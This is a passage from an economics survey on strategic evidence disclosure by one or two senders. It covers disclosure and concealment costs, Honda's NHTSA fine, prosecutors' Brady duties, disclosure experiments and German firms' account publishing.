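An ally lowers N, which gives Paul a reason to disclose more. If hiding is costly, the chance that Ray will show the report anyway is a further reason to disclose, because Paul would pay the penalty for hiding it and perhaps gain nothing. If disclosing is costly, the same chance is a reason for Paul to stay silent and let Ray pay. This is free-riding, which did not arise when the senders held separate evidence. In the uniform example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which one ally shows reports above 0.448 and the other only those above 0.548. Each would use a threshold of 0.518 if he were the only sender, so one discloses more than he would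 alone and the other less.

An opponent raises N, which makes Paul disclose less. When disclosing is costly, nothing offsets this effect, because Shell never pays to show a report at Paul's threshold. When hiding is costly, Shell does show such a report if it has it, so Paul may again pay the penalty without keeping the report hidden, which gives him a reason to disclose more. Which effect is larger depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, adding Shell raises Paul's threshold from 0.365 to 0.400, so he discloses less. With a penalty of 0.1, adding Shell lowers it from 0.318 to 0.300, so he discloses more. The two effects balance at a penalty of about 0.083.

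The table gives Paul's threshold in the uniform example when each sender has evidence half the time. It also shows whether, in general, the second sender makes Paul disclose more or less. With a shared report and a penalty for hiding, allies have several equilibria because each has more reason to show a report if the other would. When disclosing is costly and there are several equilibria, the direction comes from comparing the equilibria with the most disclosure.

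| Second sender | Hiding costs 0.1 | No cost | Disclosing costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.318 | 0.414 | 0.518 |
| Ally, separate evidence | more (0.306) | unchanged (0.414) | less (0.531) |
| Opponent, separate evidence | more (0.308) | unchanged (0.414) | less (0.529) |
| Ally, shared evidence | more (0.163 to 0.241) | more (0.333) | ambiguous (0.448 or 0.548) |
| Opponent, shared evidence | ambiguous (0.300) | less (0.500) | less (0.600) |

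## What disclosing and concealing cost in law and business

Paul's response to a second sender depends on whether showing a result costs him more or less than hiding it. The message cost c also depends on the stakes. In a case worth $1 million, with damages proportional to the judge's belief, spending $50,000 to show a result makes c equal to 0.05. In a case worth $100,000, the same expense makes c 0.5, and no result is then worth showing in the uniform example.

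Money that a party spends whether he discloses or conceals does not count towards c. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a firm that hires lawyers to sort through its documents for relevant ones and redact them. The firm pays for much of the sorting before it knows what it has, so only the later work depends on its choice. Harm that comes through the decision maker's belief doesn't count either. If a carmaker hides a report because the regulator might order a recall, the recall is part of the stakes, because it is why the carmaker wants the regulator to believe that the cars are safe.

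### What it costs to show evidence

Some disclosure costs are direct expenses. A party may have to pay lawyers, a notary to authenticate a document, or an auditor to make a figure credible. Other costs arise because the information also reaches people who can use it against the discloser. A drinks company that lists its ingredients may give away a recipe, and a firm that informs its investors also informs its competitors and staff. Marinovic and Varas quote an example from Verrecchia, in which Chrysler's chairman announced that the company's fortunes had improved and the United Auto Workers union responded by seeking to make fewer concessions. They also cite a 2012 study by Ellis, Fee and Thomas, which found that such costs affect what firms disclose about their large customers.

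Disclosing good news usually costs more than disclosing bad news. A union asks for more when a firm reports higher profits, and buyers will believe a seller who admits a fault even if he has no certificate. Good news can also be harder to prove. An inspector may have to check every part of a machine to show that it works, but needs only one broken part to show that it doesn't.

These costs are hard to quantify because companies seldom publish how much business they lost by disclosing information. Bertomeu and colleagues' estimate from managers' earnings forecasts does not separate such losses from the costs of concealing.

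### Honda's $70 million

Penalties for silence are easier to measure because regulators announce them. Congress passed the TREAD Act after a recall over rollover accidents involving Ford and Firestone (Glinton, 2015). The act requires carmakers to give the government early warning of possible defects. A company that makes 5,000 or more light vehicles must file quarterly reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims.

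According to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Fines Honda $70M for Lapses in Reporting* (2015), regulators ordered an audit of Honda in September 2014, and in November the company admitted that it had failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury, going back 11 years. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in December, Honda agreed to pay $35 million for these omissions and another $35 million for leaving out certain warranty claims and customer campaigns. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) announced the penalty on January 8, 2015, and Honda paid it in full on January 20. The company also had to supply the missing reports, write new procedures, train its staff and undergo two outside audits.

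Honda did not admit to hiding anything on purpose. It said that staff had failed to enter the dates of some claims in a database, coding problems had kept other claims out of the reports, and it had read the rules as excluding certain documents from third parties. But according to a news report by Angelo Young, Honda had known of the failing since 2011. Before then, it may have been closer to a sender who doesn't know what evidence he has, but afterward it looks more like one who chose to stay silent.

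The fine for the unreported deaths and injuries was about $20,000 per claim. Because Honda might not have been caught, the expected cost of hiding a claim was lower, and would have been about $2,000 with a one in ten chance of detection. According to NHTSA, the law capped the fine at $35 million for each series of violations, so a company already at the cap paid nothing extra for hiding one more claim. The government had proposed raising the cap to $300 million. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety complained in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Honda Fined $70 Million* that the penalty was too small, given that Honda had failed to report defects in Takata airbags.

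Some companies have paid far more. Marinovic and Varas mention Toyota, which paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into how it handled cars that accelerated unintentionally. They also mention the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a case that was partly about withheld evidence on the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four of its employees had told the government about two internal studies.

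### The prosecutor's duty

Under the US Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, a prosecutor must give the defendant any favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. Evidence is material if disclosing it could change the outcome. Daughety and Reinganum (2018), in *Evidence Suppression by Prosecutors*, describe how later decisions extended the duty to evidence that discredits a witness, evidence that only the police hold, and perjury that the prosecution should have known about.

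By 1999, John Thompson had spent 14 years on death row in Louisiana for murder. Less than four weeks before his scheduled execution, a private investigator found blood evidence that prosecutors had suppressed in a separate robbery case against him. A new trial cleared him of the murder. He then won $14 million in compensation, but the Supreme Court voided the award five to four.

Prosecutors who suppress evidence seldom face serious consequences. *The Brady Database* (Garrett, Gershowitz and Teitcher, 2024) examined more than 800 claims from five years of state and federal cases. Courts found violations in 10 per cent of them and almost never referred the prosecutors to the bar for discipline. The defendants who obtained relief had waited ten years on average. A fact sheet from the NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, covers 620 rulings. In 145 of those cases the prosecution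 had failed to disclose favourable information, and it still won 124 of them. *Understanding Brady Violations* (McAward, 2025) found that bad faith was common but that a substantial minority of violations came from honest mistakes by prosecutors or from suppression by the police.

In Daughety and Reinganum's model, a prosecutor gains from a conviction but suffers a moral cost if he knowingly helps to convict an innocent person. If the defendant later finds the evidence, a judge overturns the conviction and may investigate. Suppose that a conviction is worth 100 to the prosecutor and that the defendant has a 20 per cent chance of finding the evidence. A judge would then investigate with probability 0.25 and prove suppression half the time, and the penalty is 400. Suppression gains him 80 on average, less an expected penalty of

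0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 400 = 10,

so he suppresses the evidence if his moral cost is below 70.

A judge investigates only when suppression seems likely enough to justify the trouble, so the chance of an investigation can change, and we can't treat the 10 as a fixed concealment cost. If all prosecutors disclosed, no judge would investigate, and some prosecutors would start to suppress evidence again. Some suppression therefore remains however large the penalty is, and a larger penalty deters less than it otherwise would because judges investigate less.

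Treating the cost as fixed works less well when two prosecutors work on the same case. If both receive the evidence, it stays hidden only if both suppress it. If each would suppress it with probability 0.6, it stays hidden with probability 0.36, compared with 0.6 when only one of them has it. Daughety and Reinganum prove that a team always suppresses less when both members see the evidence than when only one does, even after judges adjust how often they investigate. But if judges cannot see how the team handles evidence, its members prefer that whoever receives it not share it.

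The model also implies that disclosures within such a team can be substitutes, even though the penalty is for silence. If the chance of investigation is fixed, a prosecutor's decision does not depend on his colleague's, because his own decision matters only if the colleague also suppresses the evidence. But judges who expect the colleague to disclose will investigate less often, so the first prosecutor has less to fear from staying silent.

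### Damages for what the buyer lost

Honda paid its fine to the government. A seller who withholds evidence may instead have to compensate the buyer, which can reduce disclosure rather than increase it. In *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studied damages proportional to the buyer's overpayment, the difference between what she paid and what she would have paid had the seller disclosed. He found that the seller discloses less often when the damages are a larger multiple of the overpayment or when detection is more likely.

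An earlier version of the paper, Dye (2015), *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, explains why. A seller at the threshold gets the same price whether or not he discloses, so the buyer doesn't overpay him and he would owe her no damages. The threat of damages therefore gives him no reason to disclose, but it makes the buyer willing to pay more when a seller is silent, because she may get some of her money back. This makes silence more profitable, so more sellers withhold information.

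The table applies several penalties to the uniform example. The sender is now a seller who has evidence half the time and can disclose it for free. The price equals the buyer's belief that the product works plus any compensation she expects.

| Expected penalty for hiding evidence | Who receives it | Disclosure threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 |
| 0.1 | the state | 0.318 |
| 0.1 | the buyer | 0.342 |
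| Half the overpayment | the state | 0.414 |
| Half the overpayment | the buyer | 0.449 |

A fixed penalty for concealment increases disclosure because it also applies to the seller at the threshold. The increase is slightly smaller when the buyer receives the money, because she then pays a silent seller more.

Damages of Dye's kind do not make disclosures complements either. If the buyer also hears from an independent source before she pays, the threshold stays at 0.449. At the threshold, the price she pays when the seller stays silent already equals his private belief, and new evidence moves the two together, just as it does when there is no message cost. Dye similarly found that public information released before the seller decides does not change how often he discloses. Treating these damages as a fixed concealment cost would therefore be misleading, since they are closer to a cost of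 zero.

Higher damages may still do some good by encouraging the seller to improve the asset beforehand, as they do in an extension of Dye's model. Improving it makes him less likely to end up with bad news he wants to hide. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes*, argue that Dye's main result holds for managers who disclose sparingly, and that higher damages may lead these managers to change their whole approach to disclosure.

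### Lawsuits, reputation and the threat of regulation

In Marinovic and Varas's basic model, managers face a fixed penalty only for hiding bad news. They can disclose bad news for free, but disclosing good news is costly. Suppose that a manager's yearly payoff is his firm's share price, which lies between 0 and 1. Outside news exposes hidden bad news once every two years on average, and the penalty is then 0.8, so the expected penalty for hiding bad news is 0.4 a year. If the bad news is permanent and disclosing good news is costly enough, the price of a silent firm falls gradually to 0.4 and stays there, while managers with bad news release it at unpredictable times. They cannot all be expected to release it at once, because silence would then prove that a firm was sound, its price would jump, and managers would again gain by hiding bad news.

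So a fixed penalty is a reasonable assumption here, but a single message cost for all evidence is not. Suppose that in the uniform example it costs Paul 0.1 to show a result above 0.5 and 0.1 to hide one below 0.5. The judge's belief after his silence is 0.419. Paul hides results below 0.319, as he would with an ordinary concealment cost. He also hides those between 0.5 and 0.519, because showing them would raise the judge's belief by less than 0.1. A second sender with separate evidence makes him show more of his bad results and fewer of his good ones.

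Marinovic and Varas also consider a whistle-blower who decides how hard to look for hidden bad news. Under the American False Claims Act, a whistle-blower can receive 15 to 25 per cent of what the government recovers if it joins his lawsuit. He has no reason to look unless he thinks something is hidden, so some concealment again continues whatever the penalty.

A sender who stays silent may also damage his reputation. Bourjade and Jullien (2011), in *The roles of reputation and transparency on the behavior of biased experts*, studied an expert who favours one decision but also cares about his standing in the market for experts. Kartik and colleagues compare the loss of reputation in this model to a concealment cost. The comparison seems right about the direction of the effect, because Bourjade and Jullien found that a second expert can give the first more reason to report truthfully. But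 the size of the loss depends on what future clients conclude about the expert, and they may be able to conclude more if someone else has reported on the same question. A fixed cost would then understate how much one expert's report encourages the other's.

Silence can also become less costly when others disclose. In Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, firms disclose more to ward off stricter regulation, but mostly only just enough to prevent it. In many cases, regulation can be prevented only if some firms disclose more than others, which allows free-riding. Each firm would like the others to remove the threat, so one firm's disclosure can replace another's even though silence is the costly choice.

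### A duty to disclose and the incentive to find out

Kartik and colleagues treat mandatory disclosure as an infinite concealment cost, but in the uniform example an expected penalty of 0.5 is enough to make the sender disclose every result. A legal duty with small fines and few inspections may carry a much lower expected penalty, and the sender can then decide whether to comply.

Even a perfectly enforced duty to disclose covers only the evidence that someone has. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994) studied people who choose both whether to acquire information and whether to disclose it. As Daughety and Reinganum summarise their finding, mandatory disclosure may discourage people from acquiring the information.

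Suppose Paul can buy a test for 0.05 that always gives a result, and the judge cannot see whether he bought it. His private belief after the test is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and showing a result is free. If a duty to disclose were perfectly enforced, he would have to show whatever he found. The judge's belief would then average 0.5 with the test and be 0.5 without it, so Paul would not buy the test.

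Without the duty, Paul can hide a bad result. If the judge thought he had not bought the test, she would believe 0.5 after his silence, and being able to show only results above 0.5 would be worth 0.125 to him on average. That is more than the price of the test, so she has to expect him to buy it. She then takes silence to mean the worst possible result, so he shows her every result. With the duty, he doesn't buy the test, and the judge learns none of the evidence. He is 0.05 better off than without it because he avoids paying for a test that doesn't help him on average.

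The example assumes that Paul has no other use for the test, whereas a carmaker, for instance, also wants to know about defects to build better cars. The problem is more serious when evidence is useful only for persuading others. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2011), whom Daughety and Reinganum cite, applied the argument to *Brady* and showed that a prosecutor who must hand over whatever he finds may search less, which can harm an innocent defendant. In Thompson's case, the prosecutors appear to have avoided finding out his blood type, which differed from that of the blood evidence. Honda's settlement addressed a related problem by requiring the company to improve how it collected reports as well as to pass them on.

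### Four settings

If the rules do not require a party to a civil suit to reveal an expert's findings, that party probably faces a net disclosure cost. Disclosing means paying for a report and perhaps for testimony, while silence carries no penalty. Kartik and colleagues classify all litigation discovery as a case of net disclosure cost. However, Rule 26 makes much of discovery compulsory, and where a court would punish a party for withholding something, concealing it may cost more than disclosing it. The size of the cost relative to the sum in dispute is also uncertain.

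A company that reports to investors probably faces a disclosure cost when its good news would help a rival, and a concealment cost when hiding bad news could lead to a lawsuit. Kartik and colleagues list financial disclosures that inform competitors as an example of disclosure costs, and duties to disclose in securities markets as an example of concealment costs. If investors can recover only a share of what they overpaid, Dye's argument suggests that the threat of a lawsuit may do little to make a company disclose when it is nearly indifferent between disclosing and concealing.

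A company that must report deaths and injuries to a safety regulator probably faces a net concealment cost, because filing a report costs little and the law punishes omissions. It is uncertain how likely the company thinks it is to be caught, and whether it has already reached a cap on fines. Given Honda's explanations, it is also unclear how many omissions are deliberate.

Prosecutors with evidence that helps the defendant probably also face a net concealment cost, but it comes more from conscience than from sanctions, so it varies between prosecutors and outsiders cannot observe it. Even if we knew the sign of the net cost, we could not safely predict that prosecutors would disclose more when the defence has better evidence, because they care about the verdict, and their payoff is far from linear in the jury's belief.

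## Laboratory experiments

In court, it is often unclear whether a party loses more by showing evidence or by hiding it. In the laboratory, an experimenter can set the cost of disclosing or concealing, tell everyone which way each sender is biased, and record what evidence the silent senders had. Experimenters have tested several steps of the theory separately. No published experiment seems to have tested the central prediction, that whether disclosing or concealing is costly determines how two senders respond to each other.

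### Where unravelling stops

Jin and colleagues tested a simple version of the disclosure game, in which disclosure is free and everyone knows that the sender is informed. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds with changing partners. In each round the computer drew a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it only to the sender, who could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number and could choose half-numbers such as 2.5. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so in theory senders report every number except possibly 1, as with the seller whose product has one of five levels of quality.

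Some subjects kept the same role throughout, while others switched at random. One group also learned after every round what the number had been.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
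| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

So unravelling began but stalled at 2. Without feedback, receivers guessed more than 2 on average when a sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 did better on average by hiding it. Hiding was a mistake only for senders with a 3 or more. Senders also knew how receivers responded to silence. When asked afterwards, the fixed-role group estimated the guess at 2.27 on average, and the true figure was 2.24.

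The receivers' beliefs were less accurate. In the fixed-role group, they thought that senders with a 2 reported it about 27 per cent of the time, when the true rate was 42 per cent, and they also underestimated the rate for 3. They therefore overestimated how often silence concealed a middling number. In an extra round at ten times the pay, they still earned 9.3 per cent less than the best guess would have, compared with 10.5 per cent less before. Telling subjects how often senders in their session had reported each number made no significant difference either.

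Learning the hidden number after each round made guesses more accurate. In the last 15 rounds, the group with this feedback guessed 1.50 after silence, when the hidden numbers averaged 1.46. The fixed-role group without feedback still guessed 2.18, when the average was 1.59. A judge is probably more like the group without feedback, since she seldom finds out what a silent party had in its files.

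Other laboratories have found incomplete unravelling. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann suggest that people may reason only a few steps ahead. The falling rates in the table fit this explanation, because a sender with a 2 has to rely on more steps than a sender with a 4. But Jin and colleagues show that even a sender who reasons perfectly should hide a 2 from receivers like these.

The theory of two senders still holds when receivers are naive, though its numbers change. In the uniform example, a judge who ignores Paul's silence keeps her belief at 0.5, as she did after silence from the expert whose bias she didn't know. With such a judge, a public test with an accuracy of 0.90 still discourages disclosure when disclosing is costly and encourages it when concealing is costly, by about as much as with a judge who interprets silence correctly.

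### Showing the best of many results

Jin's senders had one fact to show or hide, but a litigant may have dozens of test results and time to present only three. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared hiding evidence with selecting which evidence to show, in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender saw its colour and a number of balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. A red urn held 45 per cent A's and 10 per cent D's, and a yellow urn the reverse. The sender could show the receiver up to one ball in some treatments and up to three in others. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red, and the sender earned more the higher this estimate was.

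Senders could show a maximum of either one or three balls. When they had only as many balls as they could show, they hid about a third of them, more than the theory predicts. When they had 10 or 50, they showed nearly as many as they could and picked their best ones, so a rule forcing them to show the maximum would have changed little.

The table shows how informative senders' disclosures were, measured as the correlation between the urn's colour and the guess of an ideal receiver who knew how senders in that treatment behaved. The figures come from the last 15 of 30 rounds.

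| | As many balls as the sender can show | 10 balls | 50 balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows up to one: observed | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Shows up to one: predicted | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Shows up to three: observed | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Shows up to three: predicted | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.22 |

In the theory, a better-informed rival has results more often, or more accurate ones. But a rival who runs 50 tests and shows only the best one is a worse source than a rival with a single test, because nearly everyone with 50 balls can find an A. If Ray bought more tests of this kind, Paul should respond as though Ray had become less informative.

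Senders with 50 balls revealed much more than predicted because some of them, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, would not mislead. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow, although this cost them money. They made up 9 per cent of senders who could show three of 10 balls and 17 per cent of those who could show three of 50. Among those with 50 balls, they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who played roughly as the theory predicts. They may bear a private concealment cost that remains even when the experimenter sets the message cost to zero.

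Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they guessed 0.82 on average when the sender had one ball and 0.64 when he had 50. The first guess is almost exactly right for a sender who always shows an A. The second is too high, since the best guess given how senders actually behaved was about 0.55, according to the paper's regression. Receivers made errors of similar size about hidden and selected evidence, but selection did more harm overall because it was far more common.

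### Forecasting how another person will update

The theory of two senders assumes that a sender forecasts the decision maker's belief in line with the averaging rule and IVP.

Agranov and Detkova tested both on about 600 Americans recruited online in 2024. They used participants' existing opinions about twelve factual statements, for example that rhino horn consists of the same protein as hair, or that more than 10 per cent of the 2023 federal budget went on foreign aid. Each participant first gave the probability that a statement was true. In the main treatment, with 202 participants, he then learned the probability that a group of earlier participants had given. He also learned that each of them had seen a signal that was right with probability 0.65 or 0.90, but not the signal's content. He then predicted their average belief after they had seen the signal. One participant in five had a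 chance of a $10 bonus, which depended on his answer to a randomly chosen question.

When the forecaster's and the group's starting beliefs were within five percentage points of each other, forecasts followed the averaging rule closely. The mean forecast did not differ significantly from the group's starting belief when the signal was weaker, and differed from it by about five points when the signal was stronger. This supports the assumption that what a rival shows does not change the value of disclosing.

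When the two started further apart, participants expected the signal to move the group closer to their own view, by about 12 points with the weaker signal and 17 with the stronger. That difference is small given how much the signals differed, and nearly all of it came from pairs who started more than 40 points apart. For the other pairs, and for politically sensitive statements, participants expected about the same movement from either signal.

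This result poses a difficulty for the theory of disclosure, because the sender at the threshold is usually close to the decision maker. With a disclosure cost of 0.1 and no rival, the two are ten points apart, well within the range where accuracy made no difference.

Other treatments help to explain the pattern. Some participants learned which signal an earlier participant had seen and predicted that person's new belief. They expected others to respond less to the signal than they did. Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the logarithm of the prior odds. Agranov and Detkova estimate that people gave their own prior 55 per cent of its proper weight in this sum, and the signal 46 per cent, but expected others to give them only 31 and 43 per cent. When the signal gets too little weight, a strong signal looks less different from a weak one than it should.

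The table applies the second pair of weights to Paul at his threshold. It shows how much higher he expects the judge's final belief to be if he discloses, before subtracting the cost. These figures are calculated from the estimates, and nobody has observed them in a disclosure game.

| What else the judge will see | Paul expects her to follow Bayes' rule | Paul expects her to update as participants expected |
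|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| A test with an accuracy of 0.65 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| A test with an accuracy of 0.90 | 0.037 | 0.025 |

In both columns, other evidence makes disclosing less worthwhile, so when disclosing is costly Paul stops disclosing, as the theory predicts. When concealing is costly, other evidence reduces his gain from hiding in almost the same way, so he discloses more. In the last column the effect has the same direction, but Paul responds hardly any more strongly when his rival is better informed.

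The last column probably exaggerates the effect of a weak test. With such a low weight on the prior, even a worthless test would pull the judge's belief most of the way to 0.5, and participants who shared the group's starting belief did not expect so large a shift. Their average forecasts showed a slight pull towards the middle, but their median forecasts showed almost none. Some of the 12-point movement may come from the same pull, because most groups started far from 50 per cent. A treatment with a worthless signal would have measured this pull.

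Participants also seemed to give the group's opinion some weight when they judged how likely each signal was. That is reasonable for rhino horn, since a stranger may know something about it, but Paul has no such reason to defer to the judge.

Agranov and Detkova apply their result to the voluntary tests that Kartik and colleagues study, where a more accurate test attracts fewer people. They argue that if people respond weakly to accuracy, a more accurate test should deter fewer of them than the theory predicts, which could raise welfare.

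### When a public signal makes silence look better

Other evidence can also discourage disclosure because the receiver is naive. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, modelled a public signal correlated with the sender's information and receivers who are partly naive about silence. They then varied the correlation in a laboratory experiment. Senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, and receivers' guesses after silence rose towards the signal. The signal could leave receivers less informed than they would be without it.

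To see why, go back to the secret numbers and take a receiver who ignores silence completely. With no other information she guesses 3 when the sender says nothing, so only senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by hiding. Now suppose a public forecast raises her estimate to 4. A sender with a 3 also hides his number, and her guess about him, which used to be right, is now too high. (Chen and Jin's receivers are only partly naive, so they would discount silence to some extent.)

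The loss was largest when the signal was moderately correlated with the number. Such a signal changes what receivers believe after silence enough to reduce disclosure, but it is too noisy to replace the lost information. A signal that is nearly unrelated to the number doesn't change those beliefs, and one that follows it closely gives receivers most of what the sender would have disclosed.

The cost mechanism requires a message cost but no naivety, and it depends on how informative Paul expects the other evidence to be. Naivety can produce crowding out even when disclosure is free, because of the signal's content.

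The secret-number example also doesn't carry over to the two litigants. Once the number is disclosed, the receiver knows the answer, so the forecast can raise her guess only if the sender stays silent. Paul's result doesn't establish whether Shell was at fault. A favourable public signal therefore raises the judge's belief whether or not he shows his result, provided the signal's errors are independent of the errors in his result. If the message cost were zero, he would show the same results as before, even with a naive judge.

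It would be hard to tell the two mechanisms apart from receivers' losses alone, because in the earlier example of the public record that could clear Shell, the judge was also worse off only for a middle range of accuracy. Telling receivers after each round what silent senders had been hiding might separate the mechanisms. Crowding out that depends on naivety should then fade, as the errors did in Jin's experiment, while crowding out that depends on cost should remain.

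### Two senders and one receiver

*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth 2019) added a second sender to Jin's game. The 173 subjects, at the University of Nottingham, played 30 rounds without feedback. The receiver faced one sender in one treatment and two in the other. When there were two, each had his own secret number, and the receiver saw their messages side by side. She guessed both numbers and named the sender she preferred. The computer then picked one of the two senders, choosing her favourite with 75 per cent probability. The sender it picked earned an amount that depended on her guess about him, and the other earned nothing.

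| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who disclosed a 1 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Senders who disclosed a 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| Senders who disclosed a 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Senders who disclosed a 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Senders who disclosed a 5 | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |

Competition made senders disclose more, especially those with a 2 or a 3. Receivers' guesses about silent senders did not fall significantly, although Sheth had expected that seeing a number next to a blank would make receivers more suspicious of the blank. Because the hidden numbers were now lower, receivers overestimated them by 0.62 instead of 0.44. Receivers still earned more with two senders, both because senders stayed silent less often and because receivers could favour the sender who disclosed. With equal weight on both senders,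 the gain was only marginally significant.

Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, had buyers bid for what sellers offered. Competition again increased disclosure, but buyers became more naive, which offset the benefit. The experimenters traced this to framing, since merely describing a situation as competitive changed how buyers behaved. They compare the greater naivety with the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks once they feel safer. In a companion experiment, *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (2025), Koch, Penczynski and Zhang found that buyers' scepticism depended on the context, and suggest that naivety may be less common where real-world features prompt scrutiny.

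The two competition experiments differ on whether the receiver gains, but in both she is less sceptical than the senders' behaviour warrants. In the uniform example, if the judge trusted Paul's silence more because Ray was in court, Paul would have a reason to disclose less, and his disclosure threshold would rise even with no message cost.

Sheth's result concerns a different kind of rivalry, so it isn't evidence for strategic complements. The two secret numbers are independent, so the receiver can't learn about one from the other, and the theory of separate evidence predicts no interaction through beliefs. Senders disclosed more in order to be picked. When one of the two senders disclosed, receivers preferred the silent one only about 3 per cent of the time, which left him with a 26 per cent chance of being picked, compared with 50 per cent if both were silent.

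Staying silent therefore hurt a sender, and the rival's choice affected how much. Yet the choices that Sheth reports imply that, for a sender with a 2, disclosing multiplied his chance of being picked by about 1.4, whether or not the rival disclosed. He had a reason to disclose more than he would without a rival, but little reason to base his choice on how much the rival disclosed.

*Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists* (Jansen and Pollak, 2015) came closer to the theory's assumptions about who knows what. Each of the two firms learned about demand only with some probability, so a silent firm might have had nothing to disclose. Subjects often disclosed selectively across several versions of the market. But the firms were trying to influence each other's market choices, whereas Paul and Ray are trying to influence a judge.

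### An experiment that could test the sign

Some experimenters have charged a single sender for silence. Jin and colleagues describe one such study, by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009), in which the sender could also lie and some senders paid to stay silent. To test Kartik and colleagues' result, an experimenter would have to vary both the sign of the message cost and whether there is a second sender with separate evidence about the same state.

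The uniform example could be run as an experiment, with a red or yellow urn replacing the company that was or was not at fault. Before each round, Paul names the lowest result he would show. His chance of winning a fixed prize equals the receiver's final belief that the urn is red, minus 0.1 if he takes the costly action. Varying his chance of winning instead of the amount keeps his payoff linear in her belief even if he dislikes risk.

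The second sender, Ray, wants the same thing as Paul and needs good evidence, because a second sender identical to Paul would in theory move Paul's threshold by only about 0.013. If Ray instead has proof of the urn's colour 70 per cent of the time, he shows proof that it is red and hides proof that it is yellow at each of the three costs in the table. Paul's predicted thresholds are then as follows.

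| | Hiding costs 0.1 | No cost | Disclosing costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul alone | 0.318 | 0.414 | 0.518 |
| Paul with Ray | 0.201 | 0.414 | 0.665 |

If subjects' thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.2, an experimenter would need roughly 30 subjects playing Paul in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of Ray when disclosure is costly, and a little under 50 when concealment is costly. With two identical plaintiffs and a disclosure cost, the number would be about 3,700 per group. These figures assume one threshold per person and a test at the 5 per cent level.

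In a first version of the experiment, the receiver could be a computer that applies Bayes' rule to the information that silent senders held in earlier rounds. Benndorf and colleagues used an automated receiver in a labour-market experiment with several competing senders, so that receivers' naivety could not affect the results. A second version could use human receivers.

The column with no cost is a check on the other results. If Ray's arrival moves Paul's threshold there, the cause is something outside the theory, perhaps the competitive framing that affected Penczynski's buyers. A dislike of misleading people, which acts as a concealment cost, would also affect this column. Paul's threshold would be below 0.414 when he is alone and would fall further once Ray joined him.

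A further treatment could give Ray proof only 30 per cent of the time. If people forecast beliefs as Agranov and Detkova's participants did, Paul would respond clearly to Ray's presence but much less to how often Ray has proof. An experiment that compared only a rival who rarely has proof with one who often does might find no effect, even if the theory predicted the direction correctly.

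## Studies of firms that disclose alongside rivals

Companies and their rivals regularly decide whether to publish forecasts, accounts and test results. Researchers can therefore study far more disclosures than they could stage in a laboratory, with much more money at stake. Some have found that firms disclose less when their peers disclose more, and others have found that firms disclose more.

### When rivals' reports replace a firm's own

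German law has required limited-liability companies to publish accounts since the 1980s, but for years hardly anyone enforced it, and only 5 to 10 per cent of companies complied. A reform in 2007 brought central enforcement and escalating fines, and compliance rose above 90 per cent. Firms with unlimited liability had no such duty before or after the reform. *When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021 draft) studies what happened to these unregulated firms' disclosures.

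The first dataset came from Creditreform, Germany's leading credit bureau. After the reform, the share of regulated firms whose accounts the bureau held rose by about 28 percentage points, or 68 per cent. The share of unregulated firms fell by about 14 points, or 43 per cent. The fall began only after the regulated firms' accounts had appeared, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

But these figures show what the bureau collected, not what firms were willing to disclose. Creditreform uses the accounts it has to estimate the sales and assets of other firms in the same industry, so it may have asked unregulated firms for less information.

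The second comparison measures disclosure directly. Limited-liability firms above a certain size must publish much fuller accounts than those just below it. Breuer and colleagues measured the number of characters in each firm's filing per reader click, and used much larger firms to estimate what firms near the limit would publish voluntarily. Firms just above the limit published about 65 per cent more than this estimate, and firms just below it about 35 per cent less. These figures imply that unregulated firms cut their disclosure by about 5 per cent when regulated firms increase theirs by 10 per cent.

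The estimate assumes that, without the rules, disclosure per reader would be the same for small and large firms. Another finding depends less on this assumption. The gap between firms just above and just below the limit was wider in industries where firms' assets moved together more closely, so that one firm's accounts reveal more about another.

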